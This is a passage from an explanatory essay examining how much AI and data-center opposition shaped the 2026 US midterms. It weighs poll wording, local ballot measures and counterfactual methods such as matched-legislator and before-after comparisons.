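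With the 56% for AI and data centers, the five figures total 382%, so the average voter must have called almost four of the five issues crucial or major. Respondents didn't have to choose between issues, so a voter who would cross party lines over a data center and one who dislikes data centers but votes as usual could both honestly call the issue major. The ranking is more informative than the 56%, and it puts AI and data centers well behind the other four.

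Counting only voters who answered "crucial" lowers the figure from 56% to 23%. This narrower count is closer to what most people mean by an issue that drove a vote, and 23% is still a lot of voters. But a voter who found the issue crucial could have been certain to vote for the same candidate without it.

TrueDot ran an experiment to test how much the form of the question inflates the share of voters who say an issue influenced their vote. It randomly split its 1,952 respondents into two halves. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in the second half, 33% said data centers had influenced their vote.

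Because the halves were random, the 24-point gap can't come from one group caring more about data centers, except by chance. If the halves were equal in size and behaved like simple random samples, chance would account for only about 4 points either way. OpenAI's sponsorship isn't a good explanation either, because OpenAI paid for both numbers.

The most likely cause is the phrase "how much", which implies that the issue had some influence, so a respondent who felt none has to contradict the question. Answering "some" is easier and also lets people express dislike of data centers. "No" is an ordinary answer to a yes-or-no question. Pollsters have long known about this sort of effect. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did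 so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

The 33% figure may be too low. Voters who were only slightly influenced by data centers may answer "no", and some people say no because they expect a yes to bring more questions. The gap between 33% and 57% in the experiment shows that about a quarter of respondents will say yes or no depending on how a pollster asks. Data centers probably did not decide these respondents' votes.

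Even the 33% may include people with a different complaint. In the same poll, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the facilities themselves.

### Do voters know what moved them?

All of this assumes that voters could give the right answer if asked properly. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) doubted this in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none mentioned position when asked for their reasons. Nearly all denied that position could have mattered when asked about it directly.

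Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices, and instead report a plausible cause that they work out much as an onlooker would. In several of their studies, outsiders who guessed what had influenced a choice gave much the same answers as the people who had made it.

By November 2026, voters had heard for months that data centers were deciding elections. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, some of the 56% were repeating a theory they had picked up from the news, and the journalists who then reported the 56% as confirmation were partly reporting the effect of their own coverage. The low figures have the same problem, because "the economy" is the answer people expect from a sensible voter.

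Smith and Miller (1978) replied in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* that people do sometimes know why they acted, and that Nisbett and Wilson had chosen influences their subjects had little chance of noticing. People pick stockings in a moment and wouldn't consider shelf position a reason for their choice. But a Republican who sat through six zoning hearings and then voted for a Democrat for the first time probably knows why. Self-reports are likely to be most reliable for the few voters who consciously switched, and least reliable for the large group who think an issue played some part.

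### "Does it make you more or less likely to vote for the candidate?"

A pollster can describe a position, such as support for a new data center, and ask whether it would make the respondent more or less likely to vote for a candidate who held it. Campaign groups like this question because it seems to measure an effect on votes directly. If 60% say "less likely" and 15% say "more likely", the group announces that the position loses votes.

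A committed Democrat who disapproves of a Republican senator's support for data centers will say it makes her "less likely" to vote for him, even though her chance of doing so was already zero. She answers this way because the question gives her no better way to express her disapproval.

In experiments reported in *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) found that people asked how some information has changed their attitude tend to report the attitude itself. They call this response substitution. To reduce it, they propose asking respondents how they would vote, and then how they would have voted had they not known the information. A committed Democrat can then answer "for the Democrat" both times, which correctly shows no change. In their tests, this counterfactual format removed much of the bias, though it still relies on people being able to imagine what they would have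 thought.

Analysts can also mistake an opinion that goes along with a vote for the cause of it. CBS News wrote that opposition to data centers benefited Democratic candidates, since most voters who opposed one in their community backed Democrats. But the pooled poll's own figures show that most of these voters would have backed Democrats even if the issue had changed nobody's vote. Democrats, Republicans and independents each made up about a third of voters, and 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a local data center. If opponents and supporters within each group had voted alike, about 59% of opponents would have voted Democratic, compared with 54% of all voters, because more of the opponents were Democrats. CBS may still be right that the issue helped Democratic candidates, but their majority among opponents isn't evidence for it.

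A party's lead on an issue is similarly weak evidence that the issue mattered to people's votes. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported a Hart Research poll, publicised by the advocacy group Climate Power, that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. A party can lead by that much on an issue that hardly anyone votes on, and loyal voters tend to prefer their own party on most issues.

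### Does stated importance predict votes?

Researchers can test these reports against how people vote. If people who call an issue important give it more weight, a candidate's position on that issue should affect their votes more than it affects other people's.

In *The Role of Attitude Importance in Social Evaluation* (1988), Jon Krosnick used surveys from several presidential elections and found that voters' policy opinions were more closely tied to their choice of candidate on issues they considered important. Leeper and Robison returned to the question in *More Important, but for What Exactly?* (2020) and found that voters who rated an issue as personally important gave it hardly any more weight than voters who didn't.

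The two findings conflict, but the later one doesn't mean that every voter weighs every issue equally. The studies of governors and senators in the previous section would be hard to explain if gun owners and environmentalists voted like everyone else. A more modest reading is that the answer "very important" is a poor way to identify such voters, because many other people choose it too, perhaps because they follow the news or because it seems the responsible answer. For 2026, the 23% who called AI and data centers crucial is therefore not a good measure of the size of a single-issue bloc, since a real bloc that large would have frightened politicians far more than the gun lobby does.

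### Measuring importance through choices

Researchers can also measure how important an issue is to people by observing what they give up for it, rather than asking them directly. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2020) developed a method for this in *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate*. They first asked British respondents for their positions on 34 issues, then had them choose between alternatives that departed from those positions in different ways, so that getting their way on one issue meant losing on another.

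A survey can ask people who want both AI regulation and lower taxes to choose between a candidate who would regulate AI but raise taxes and one who would cut taxes but not regulate AI. If most pick the second, taxes matter more to them. From many such choices, with different combinations of issues, an analyst can estimate how much support a candidate loses by disagreeing with voters on each issue. This estimate is close to the issue's weight in the model of one vote, and respondents don't have to explain their choices.

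In the British results, voters' priorities differed from what the parties were arguing about. Voters attached a good deal of importance to the death penalty, which no major party was proposing to bring back, and they generally gave social questions more importance than economic ones. A "most important issue" question would miss this almost entirely, because people rarely name a subject that isn't in the news. The same could be true of AI regulation if voters would mind a great deal about a candidate taking the wrong side but don't think of the issue when a pollster asks what matters.

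A simpler technique, called maxdiff, asks respondents to choose between issues instead of policies. They see a few issues at a time and pick the most and least important, and the analyst combines these choices into one ranking. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), prepared for the climate coalition America Is All In, used maxdiff in March 2026. AI ranked 30th of 40 issues but was rising faster than any other issue the firm tracked. A full ranking gives far more information about an issue in the lower half of the list than a question that asks only for respondents' top issue. But Blue Rose asked which issues facing America were most important, so the answers are still opinions about importance, and respondents didn't have to trade one policy for another.

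Choice experiments have the same weakness as Fowler's experiments on hypothetical candidates, because they tell respondents where the candidates stand, which many voters in 2026 may never have learned. They therefore measure how much an issue could matter to an informed voter, and it may matter much less in an actual election. But the 2026 surveys left unclear whether voters who would give something up to stop data centers would give up anything to get AI regulation, and a pollster could find out with a choice experiment that lists the two as separate issues.

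## What local votes on data centers show

A ballot measure is the most direct evidence an election can give about voters' views on an issue, because they answer a question about that issue alone, with no candidate or party label attached.

A voter's answer also has consequences, unlike an answer to a pollster. In February 2026, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data center development. Residents petitioned for a vote, and in November about 80% of voters chose to overturn each of the four rezonings, as Lundry reported. November's measures were on the same ballot as the midterm races, so most people who voted on them would probably have turned out anyway.

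But a ballot measure shows what voters prefer, not how much the issue matters to them, so Wilmington's 80% result would be possible even if nobody there chose a senator because of data centers.

### 40 of 41, or 46 of 47

Opponents of data center development won 40 of the 41 contests counted by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). Lundry, who built Redbud Consulting's tracker, counted 46 wins in 47 contests. The exception in both counts is Harwood, North Dakota.

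Both counts include 13 measures that would have allowed or helped data centers, all of which failed, and both include 21 measures in Ohio. If these are the same measures in both counts, the six extra ones on Lundry's list are restrictions outside Ohio. Some are probably in Maine, which does not report results on local questions, so Redbud Consulting had to get them from each town. The list was also still growing after the election. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cited 45 measures from the tracker on 7 November, and Lundry gave 47 the next day.

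The inclusion rules differ as well. Redbud includes a measure if the question is about data centers or if it is a voter-approval rule written to stop one. Ballotpedia's *Local ballot measure elections in 2026* generally selects measures by place (the 100 largest cities, state capitals, and all of California and Virginia) and treats data centers as a separate topic. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), Ballotpedia's data center list includes a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage, which would be hard to fit under Redbud's rule. Opponents of development won 98% of the contests on either count, so these differences don't affect the overall result.

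The margins were also wide, with 77% voting for the restrictive side in the median contest. The restrictive share of all votes combined was 73%, which suggests that larger electorates were a little less hostile to data centers, although Alhambra, a Californian city of 80,000, voted 83% for its ban. These figures are from election-night and early counts, which officials had not yet certified.

That 73% is based on about 260,000 votes, cast by a smaller number of people because each Wilmington voter could vote on four rezonings. More than 100 million Americans have voted in each recent midterm, so the people who voted on these measures were well under 1% of a midterm electorate.

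### The exception in Harwood

Harwood voted 325 to 105 against a measure that would have added steps to the approval of large industrial projects. Each project would have needed an independent technical review and at least one public hearing, and the city would have had to publish more information and give written findings before approving it. Greenwood noted that the measure would not have affected the data center that the developer Applied Digital was already building there. *Newsweek* and *Fortune* both ran headlines about a town that voted "in favor of data centers", but the question on the ballot was narrower than that.

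Harwood's mayor, Blake Hankey, opposed the measure and denied that the vote was a referendum on data centers. He said the rules would have applied to other businesses and cost too much for a small city. The regional chamber of commerce and a group of residents paid for mailers urging a "no" vote, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Michael Swartz, who campaigned for the measure, complained that officials had rewritten the ballot summary to make it sound more burdensome. He said he would probably have voted "no" himself if he had seen only that summary.

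Swartz was on the losing side and had a reason to blame the campaign. But he and the mayor agree that the proposal was not about whether Harwood voters wanted data centers, so the result is weak evidence that they do.

### How the question affected the vote

Lundry sorted the measures by type and averaged the restrictive side's share in each group:

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
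|---|---|---|
| Advisory questions on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Process rules that never mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Financial conditions on developers (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |

The process rules average 57% without Harwood, still well below every other group. Lundry also found that the restrictive side averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine that didn't.

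The words "data center" may not explain that gap. Five of the nine measures are the process rules, so for all nine to average 64%, the other four must have averaged about 80%. Wilmington's four rezonings also got about 80%. If those are the four, leaving out the words made no difference in a town where everybody knew what the land was for. Voters seem to have needed to recognise that a data center was at stake, whether or not the ballot used the phrase.

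Voters who backed the process rules also had to accept more than a limit on data centers. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, residents could get a say over a planned data center only by adopting zoning, which limits what every landowner may do. They passed it with 53% of 627 votes. *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026) reports that Grove City's rule, which got 55%, requires a public vote on large developments, including any over 50 acres. A ballot measure can therefore bundle issues too, though on a smaller scale than a candidate does. Five measures are too few to show whether this bundling or the duller wording lost more votes, and the towns may have differed in other ways.

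Opponents of data centers won all 13 contests in which they needed a "no" vote and 33 of the 34 in which they needed a "yes", so a habit of voting "yes" or "no" doesn't explain the results.

### Opposition in both parties

Ballots are secret, so evidence on how each party's supporters feel has to come from surveys. In the pooled Voter Poll, 76% of midterm voters opposed a data center in their community, and opposition was 25 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. In an August survey of 1,000 adults by the University of Massachusetts, which the researchers reported in Talking Points Memo, 65% opposed local construction. The gap between the parties was almost the same, with 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed.

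Mills reported that Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said on the *Newsweek* panel that Democrats and Republicans voted similarly in the places that passed restrictions. That is compatible with a 25-point gap in the polls, because a Republican town can ban a local data center without help from Democrats if most Republicans oppose it.

### Why support didn't fall at the ballot box

Large majorities in issue polls often shrink when people vote on an actual law. In 2016 Maine and Nevada voted on extending background checks to gun sales between private individuals. Surveys suggested that more than 80% of Americans supported the idea. Maine's measure failed with 48% of the vote, and Nevada's passed by less than one percentage point.

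In *When Mass Opinion Goes to the Ballot Box*, Robinson, Sides and Warshaw compared survey estimates of opinion in each state with the results of ballot initiatives on many subjects. The surveys were useful for predicting which proposals would do better, but popular proposals tended to get less support from voters than from survey respondents.

People who support a principle when a pollster describes it in a sentence can still dislike the details of a ballot measure that would enact it. In Maine, opponents of a gun measure asked how it would affect someone lending a rifle to a friend. Campaigns spread such objections, and voters left unsure can vote "no" to keep things as they are.

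Data centers looked vulnerable to the same problem. In June, CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported that few Americans said they knew a lot about data centers, and weakly informed opinions are usually easier for a campaign to change. Stockton University's *AI and Data Centers*, a New Jersey poll from April, found that 56% would support a ban in their own town, 22% would oppose one, and most of the rest weren't sure. Since voters can't choose "not sure" on a ballot, the closer comparison is with respondents who took a side. Of those, 72% supported a ban, and the four blanket bans on November's ballots averaged 78% support.

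This doesn't prove that support held up, because the towns that voted were probably more hostile to data centers than the average town. If 90% of a town had wanted a ban in September and 78% voted for it in November, support would have fallen by 12 points, but a comparison with New Jersey wouldn't show the drop. Polls of the same towns before the vote would be a better test. But a collapse like the one in Maine would have been easy to see, since it would have defeated many of the restrictions.

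Voters' preference for the status quo probably helped the restrictive side. A ban changes the law but keeps the farmland as it is, so a cautious voter could reasonably vote "yes". Cautious voters also had reason to vote "no" where that was the restrictive answer, as it was in many of the advisory questions and project votes. The restrictive side averaged about 80% across those questions and votes, compared with 73% for the bans and moratoriums. Some of that difference could instead come from advisory votes being nonbinding.

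Some measures also faced little organised opposition. When Monterey Park, California, voted in June to ban data centers, nobody formally campaigned against the measure. The developer had withdrawn in March and said it would stay out of the fight, according to *In a first for the country, voters in Monterey Park ban data centers* (2026). Wilmington voters rejected a project whose deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer, so they had little investment left to lose. In Harwood, where business groups and the mayor campaigned against the measure, it lost by three to one. Harwood's ballot question was also unusual, so the result can't show how much the campaign mattered, but it is a reason to doubt that restrictions would do as well against a well-funded opponent.

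### From the towns that voted to the country

The 47 contests are not a random sample. Wilmington's campaign needed 1,122 valid signatures to get its referendum, or 35% of the number who voted in the last election for governor, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. A town where that many people will sign a petition is unusual. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed, so Joplin's voters aren't included in any count.

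Organisers also learn from each other. Katzenberger (2026) reported in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* that Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed a restriction by about two to one in April, and that its backers hoped opponents elsewhere would use it as a blueprint. Campaigners who copy a successful measure will tend to try it where they expect to win.

Ohio held 21 of the 47 votes, or 45%, though it has less than 4% of the country's population. It also has more than 200 data centers, and *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026) called it the epicenter of the movement. A statewide vote would have been far better evidence, even if only about Ohio. One campaign received approval in March to collect signatures for a statewide ban on data centers above 25 megawatts. It needed 413,487 signatures by July, and the proposal did not reach the November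 ballot.

Some places with strong opposition held no vote either. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the ordinance that petitioners had challenged, so there was nothing left to vote on. Leaving out places that welcome data centers probably still made November's margins larger than they would have been in a nationwide vote.

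National polls are a better basis than local votes for claims about the country, and they also show majority opposition. The lowest recent figure comes from Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published on 23 November. Most American voters probably don't want a data center near them, but the share opposed is probably below the 77% in the median contest, and it may be much lower where nobody has proposed one.

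### From "not here" to "nowhere"

Opposing a data center in one's own town is different from opposing data centers in general. Two New Jersey polls in October asked about both nearby and more distant sites. Lundry's article reports the Stockton results, and *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh the Benefits* (Rutgers-Eagleton Poll, 2026) reports the other poll's.

| Share opposed to data centers | Own town | Neighbouring county | New Jersey | United States |
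|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockton, voters | 65% | – | 52% | 40% |
| Rutgers-Eagleton, residents | 72% | 64% | 62% | – |

Another 40% of Stockton's respondents supported data centers nationally, so the same electorate was evenly split on them nationwide but strongly opposed to having one in its own town. At least 25% of respondents must have opposed one in their own town without opposing them nationally. Rutgers-Eagleton similarly found that opposition declined with distance, mostly because strong opposition fell from 54% for the respondent's town to 39% for the state.

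These answers are consistent, because a person can reasonably want data centers to exist but not nearby. Noise, water use and the loss of farmland mostly affect the people who live near a data center, while the services it runs are available everywhere.

But if every town votes on that basis, developers may have nowhere to build, even though Stockton found only 40% opposed to data centers nationally. Each result would accurately reflect what that town wanted, but together they would produce a national policy without majority support. A senator who reads 46 local victories as a demand for a national ban would be mistaking local preferences for a national one. The opposition doesn't seem purely local, though, because most New Jerseyans in the Rutgers-Eagleton poll didn't want a data center anywhere in the state.

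### From data centers to AI regulation

A proxy issue is one that people take as a sign of opinion on another issue. After the election, people treated data centers as a proxy for AI regulation, and some evidence supports doing so. In the survey that OpenAI paid for, TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, and 15% chose harms from AI. Brent Buchanan of Cygnal heard focus groups call the buildings "soulless" and wonder whether they would expand surveillance. Mills reported that Persily thought wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the facilities.

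Electricity bills were the top concern in the TrueDot survey, at 23%. Strain on the grid tied with AI harms, and water use followed at 13%. University of Massachusetts researchers asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words, and these included environmental damage (28%) and a worse quality of life (15%). Lundry concluded that this was "an affordability election", in which data centers were the part of the affordability problem that people could see and vote against.

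Opinions about AI itself are also more mixed than opinions about data centers. In the Rutgers-Eagleton Poll, 72% opposed a data center in their town, but only 21% said AI had a negative effect on their daily lives, while 30% said positive and 42% said both. Respondents were more negative about jobs, with 43% seeing a negative effect and 14% a positive one. Someone worried about jobs might well want AI regulated, but might not care about safety reporting or preemption of state laws, the issues the two super PAC networks were fighting over.

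The remedies people support also give some evidence of why they object to data centers. In Stockton University's April poll, 84% wanted large data centers to supply their own new electricity, while 56% wanted a ban in their town. A Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, reported in E&E News' *Most NJ voters want temporary halt to building data centers, poll finds*, found 65% in favour of a moratorium until New Jersey builds more power plants. A union of construction equipment operators sponsored that poll and may have liked the condition. Still, people who objected mainly to AI would have little reason to drop their objection once the power supply improved.

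Large local majorities also vote against projects that have nothing to do with AI. In 2022 voters in Crawford County, Ohio, upheld a ban on large wind farms by a wide margin. Comparing local votes on wind farms, warehouses and data centers of similar size would help separate dislike of AI from dislike of large developments. If data centers did no worse than the others, it would be hard to argue that dislike of AI was part of the reason voters opposed them.

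The local votes are good evidence of voters' views on where data centers should be built, but fairly weak evidence of their views on AI regulation. In particular, they can't settle the dispute between Leading the Future and Public First. Brockman's company and Anthropic both depend on data centers, so a ban would hurt the main backers of both networks. None of the 47 measures was about whether an AI company should report a safety incident.

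## Testing whether an issue changed an election result

The local votes don't show whether the data center issue also helped elect governors and members of Congress. Anyone who says it did is comparing the actual result with a counterfactual, the result that would have occurred without the issue, the position or the spending.

A claim that data centers "made the difference" in Ohio's Senate race could refer to any of three comparisons. It could compare Sherrod Brown's result with how he would have done if nobody had proposed a data center in the state, if Jon Husted had opposed data centers as firmly as Brown did, or if Brown had spent the same advertising money on another subject. Brown might have done worse in the first case and equally well in the third.

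### What would have happened anyway

The president's party nearly always loses House seats in a midterm. Brookings' *Losses by the President's Party in Midterm Elections, 1862* (2024) lists losses in 37 of the 41 midterms up to 2022. One of the four exceptions hardly counts, because the House grew before the 1902 election and the opposition gained more of the new seats. Since 1946 the president's party has lost seats in 18 of 20 midterms, and its average result is a loss of about 26 seats. Fortune (2026) applied this pattern to Trump in January, ten months before the vote. An analyst would therefore have predicted Republican losses without considering data centers.

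Losses are usually larger when the president is unpopular. In Gallup's figures from 1946 to 2014, the president's party lost an average of 37 House seats when approval was below 50% and 14 when it was above 50%. The correlation between approval and seats was 0.66, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Going by Gallup's table, a forecast based on approval alone would still typically have missed by 16 or 17 seats.

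The economy matters too. Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, cite hundreds of studies that found that voters punish incumbents when incomes fall. But even several indicators together can mislead. Before the 2022 midterms, Gallup recorded its lowest midterm ratings of the economy and national satisfaction, yet Democrats lost only nine seats.

In 2026 Republicans lost more than 40 House seats under an unpopular president, which is close to Gallup's average of 37, so the seat count needs no special explanation. The popular vote was more unusual. *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (Montanaro and Conley, 2026) reports that Democrats won the House vote 56% to 42%. The table compares 2026 with earlier midterms under Republican presidents, using vote shares from *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate* (King, 2026) and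 seat counts from Brookings.

| Midterm | Democratic share of the vote | House seats Republicans lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 57.1% | 48 |
| 1982 | 55% | 26 |
| 2006 | 52% | 30 |
| 2018 | 53.4% | 42 |
| 2026 | 56.1% | more than 40 |

The Democratic share was 2.7 points higher than in 2018, Trump's first midterm, a shift of roughly 5 points in the margin between the parties. That shift gives a rough idea of the combined effect the new issues of 2026 might have had. Those issues include AI, but also the cost of living and the war in Iran, which were the main drivers of the result according to King's article. If something else helped Republicans in 2026, the new issues must have moved the margin against them by more than 5 points.

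Opinion on particular policies also tends to move against the party in power. In a 1995 article on government spending, Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat. People ask for more of something when the government does less than they want, and for less when it does too much, even if the amount they want has stayed the same. Suppose the average voter wants AI rules at 6 on a strictness scale from 0 to 10. Pollsters will find that the public wants stricter rules if the government sets them at 3, and looser rules if it sets them at 8.

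Trump promoted data centers loudly in 2026, so under the thermostatic pattern, demand for restrictions should rise somewhat, which should help Democrats somewhat. That demand should fall if Democrats pass strict rules. But the pattern depends on people noticing what the government does, and they are more likely to notice a building site than a rule about safety reports.

### How many votes could one issue have moved?

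Suppose 3% of voters treat data centers as decisive. Half of them would have chosen the same candidate anyway for other reasons, which leaves 1.5% of the electorate who switched. If 80% of the switchers moved to the Democrat, the Democrat gained 1.2% of the electorate and lost 0.3%, for a net gain of 0.9%. Each switcher takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin between them changes by twice as much, or 1.8 points. As a formula:

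change in margin = 2 × decisive share × share who would otherwise have voted differently × (share moving to the Democrat − share moving to the Republican)

By Lundry's account, Brown beat Husted by about five points. On these assumptions Brown would still have won by about three without the issue. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Treat the issue as decisive | Of these, would otherwise have voted differently | Of the switchers, moved to the Democrat | Change in margin, in points |
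|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 50% | 80% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 50% | 80% | 0.6 |
| 3% | 10% | 80% | 0.4 |
| 3% | 50% | 60% | 0.6 |
| 3% | 100% | 100% | 6.0 |
| 8.3% | 50% | 80% | 5.0 |
| 23% | 18% | 80% | 5.0 |
| 23% | 50% | 80% | 13.8 |

When Cygnal, TrueDot and NBC asked voters what had mattered to them, 1%, 3% and 23%, respectively, said data centers had. If the true figure in Ohio was 3%, data centers could have decided the Senate race only if almost all of those voters switched to Brown. If it was 23%, fewer than one in five of them needed to switch.

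The last row is hard to believe, because a shift of 13.8 points would equal the Democrats' entire lead in the national vote, so prices, the war and the president would explain none of it. Either most of the voters who called AI and data centers "crucial" would have voted for the same party anyway, or the issue moved voters in both directions. The range of possible effects is still wide. Data centers were a bigger subject in Ohio than in most states, so the decisive share there was probably above the national one. With the other assumptions unchanged, it would have needed to be about 8% to account for Brown's whole margin.

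A voter who would otherwise have stayed home moves the margin half as much as a switcher, because the other side loses nothing.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the second column, the share who would otherwise have voted differently. Surveys measure this share poorly, so political scientists have looked for comparisons that don't depend on voters' own explanations.

### Comparing legislators who voted differently

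The 2010 midterms are the best-known example. That March, Congress passed President Barack Obama's health care reform, the Affordable Care Act, and in November Democrats lost more than 60 House seats. In *One Vote Out of Step?*, Nyhan, McGhee and colleagues (2012) asked how much of that loss was due to the health care vote.

Nyhan and his co-authors compared Democrats who had voted for the bill with Democrats who had voted against it. All of them ran in the same year with the same president and economy, so the national swing against the party can't explain a difference between the two groups. But the Democrats who voted against the bill mostly came from conservative districts, where any Democrat was likely to struggle in 2010. They therefore used statistical matching, which limits the comparison to members who resemble each other and represent similar districts. *The effects of health care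 reform in 2010 and beyond* (Nyhan 2012) estimates from the matched comparison that a "yes" vote reduced a Democrat's vote share by 5.8 percentage points. The Journalist's Resource gives the average loss as 4.5%, which probably comes from another part of the analysis.

Nyhan and colleagues also tried to explain how voting for the reform had hurt Democrats. In a survey of more than 28,000 people, voters saw Democrats who had supported the reform as more liberal, and so further from their own views, even after accounting for the rest of the members' records. This perceived distance explained most of the lost support. A single vote can apparently hurt a politician by changing voters' overall opinion of them, even among voters who have no strong opinion about the bill.

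The study then simulated an election in which every Democrat in a competitive district had voted "no". Democrats held an average of 25 more seats in the simulation and had a 62% chance of keeping their House majority. Academic forecasters had expected Democrats to lose about 45 seats, and the 25 additional seats would roughly cover the gap between the forecasts and the result. However, midterm forecasts often miss by nearly as much, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

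The simulation is also less certain than the 5.8-point estimate. The bill could still have passed if one Democrat had voted "no", but it might have failed if every Democrat in a competitive district had done so. Nyhan and his co-authors warned that voters might then have seen Obama's presidency as a failure, and that Democratic donors and supporters might have become discouraged. Republicans could also have focused their advertisements on another unpopular vote. Multiplying the estimated loss for one politician who takes a position by the number of politicians who take it doesn't necessarily give the party's total loss.

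Matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure. The Monkey Cage's *Which Roll Call Votes Hurt the Democrats?* (2010), an earlier analysis of the same election, acknowledged that the roll call votes might be a proxy for party loyalty. If voters were punishing loyal Democrats in general, opposing one bill would not have saved many of them.

Health care was also an exceptional issue. LegBranch's *Do roll call votes influence member reelection prospects?* describes research in which opponents of the health care reform were about 10 points less likely to re-elect a member who had voted for it. On other votes, including the one that let gay people serve openly in the military, whether voters agreed with their member made little difference. For AI to have a similar effect in 2026, it would have to resemble health care in 2010 more than it resembled those other issues, but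 Congress had passed no comparably prominent AI law for voters to react to.

After the 2026 midterms, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) appears to make a similar comparison. The magazine had scored every member of Congress from 1 ("AI Skeptic") to 5 ("AI Booster"). It reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by then (87%) were boosters, and concluded that the members who most favoured AI were the most likely to lose.

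The 87% doesn't support that conclusion without the share of boosters among the Republicans who survived. If 80% of Republicans in competitive seats were boosters, then 15 defeats unrelated to AI would include 12 boosters on average, and 13 would be unremarkable. The score also overlaps with party. On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, so in a year when voters turned against Republicans, defeated members would tend to have booster scores even if nobody cared about data centers. (Newsweek also counted two of the five defeated Republican senators as boosters and called that 60%; it is 40%.)

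An analyst could use Newsweek's scores for a better test by matching Republican boosters with Republican sceptics from similar districts and comparing how far each group's vote fell from 2024. That would control for the swing against the party, though boosters might still differ from sceptics in other ways, such as their closeness to Trump.

### Comparing places before and after

A second approach compares places instead of politicians. Suppose the Republican vote fell by 8 points in townships where a company had proposed a data center and by 6 points in similar townships elsewhere in the state. The national swing affected both groups, and measuring each township's change from its own past vote removes lasting differences between townships. The 2-point difference between the groups could be the effect of the proposals.

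Something else that changed only in those townships could also have caused them. A long dispute about shark attacks shows how easily that can happen.

In July 1916, sharks killed four people in or near two counties on the New Jersey shore. President Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election that November. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels compared the four New Jersey counties that depended on beach tourism with the rest of the state and estimated that the attacks had cost Wilson about 3 points in the beach counties. They calculated that a difference this large had less than a 1% probability of arising by chance. They concluded that voters punish politicians for misfortunes no politician could have prevented.

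In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2017; final version 2018), Fowler and Hall first looked for the same effect elsewhere. Across all 97 fatal shark attacks in the United States from 1872 to 2012, the president's party lost about half a percentage point in the affected counties, too little to distinguish from zero. They then reanalyzed the New Jersey result, varying choices such as which counties to count as beach counties and whether to leave out Essex County. Of 396 versions, 91% gave a smaller effect than the original and 74% were not statistically significant.

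Their most damaging evidence came from placebo tests, in which a researcher looks for an effect where there can't be one. Fowler and Hall compared coastal with inland counties in nearly 600 state elections without a recent shark attack. In 32% of these elections the difference was as large as the one in New Jersey, and in 27% it was statistically significant by the usual calculation. Coastal counties often swing differently from inland ones for reasons unrelated to sharks. The usual calculation treats counties as independent of one another, so when neighbouring counties move together, it underestimates how often such differences arise by chance. Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?* explains that the probability of getting the original result by chance was nearer 32% than 1%.

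Achen and Bartels rejected almost all of this. They had never claimed that shark attacks in general affect elections. The 1916 attacks emptied three-quarters of the rooms at shore resorts in high season, and people explicitly blamed Wilson, which was not true of most of the other 96 attacks. They thought some of the alternative versions were absurd, including one that counted the Hudson County docks as beach. They also pointed out that other causes of coastal swings don't rule out sharks as the cause in 1916. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026), published in *American Politics Research*, continued the argument.

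Achen and Bartels are right that the placebo tests can't prove the sharks had no effect. But if a third of elections without sharks produce the same gap, the gap alone is weak evidence that sharks reduced Wilson's vote. Their knowledge of New Jersey politics makes that explanation more plausible, but it doesn't make the measurement more precise.

Data centers are more likely than shark attacks to have a real effect on votes, because politicians approve them and Democrats spent months blaming Republicans for them. But the statistical problem is the same. Developers want open land near large power lines, so the affected townships are likely to resemble each other and could swing together for other reasons. An analyst can check this by running the same comparison on the same townships in 2018 and 2022, before most of the projects existed. If the townships often moved 2 points away from their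 neighbors in those years, another 2-point move in 2026 would be weak evidence that data centers changed votes.

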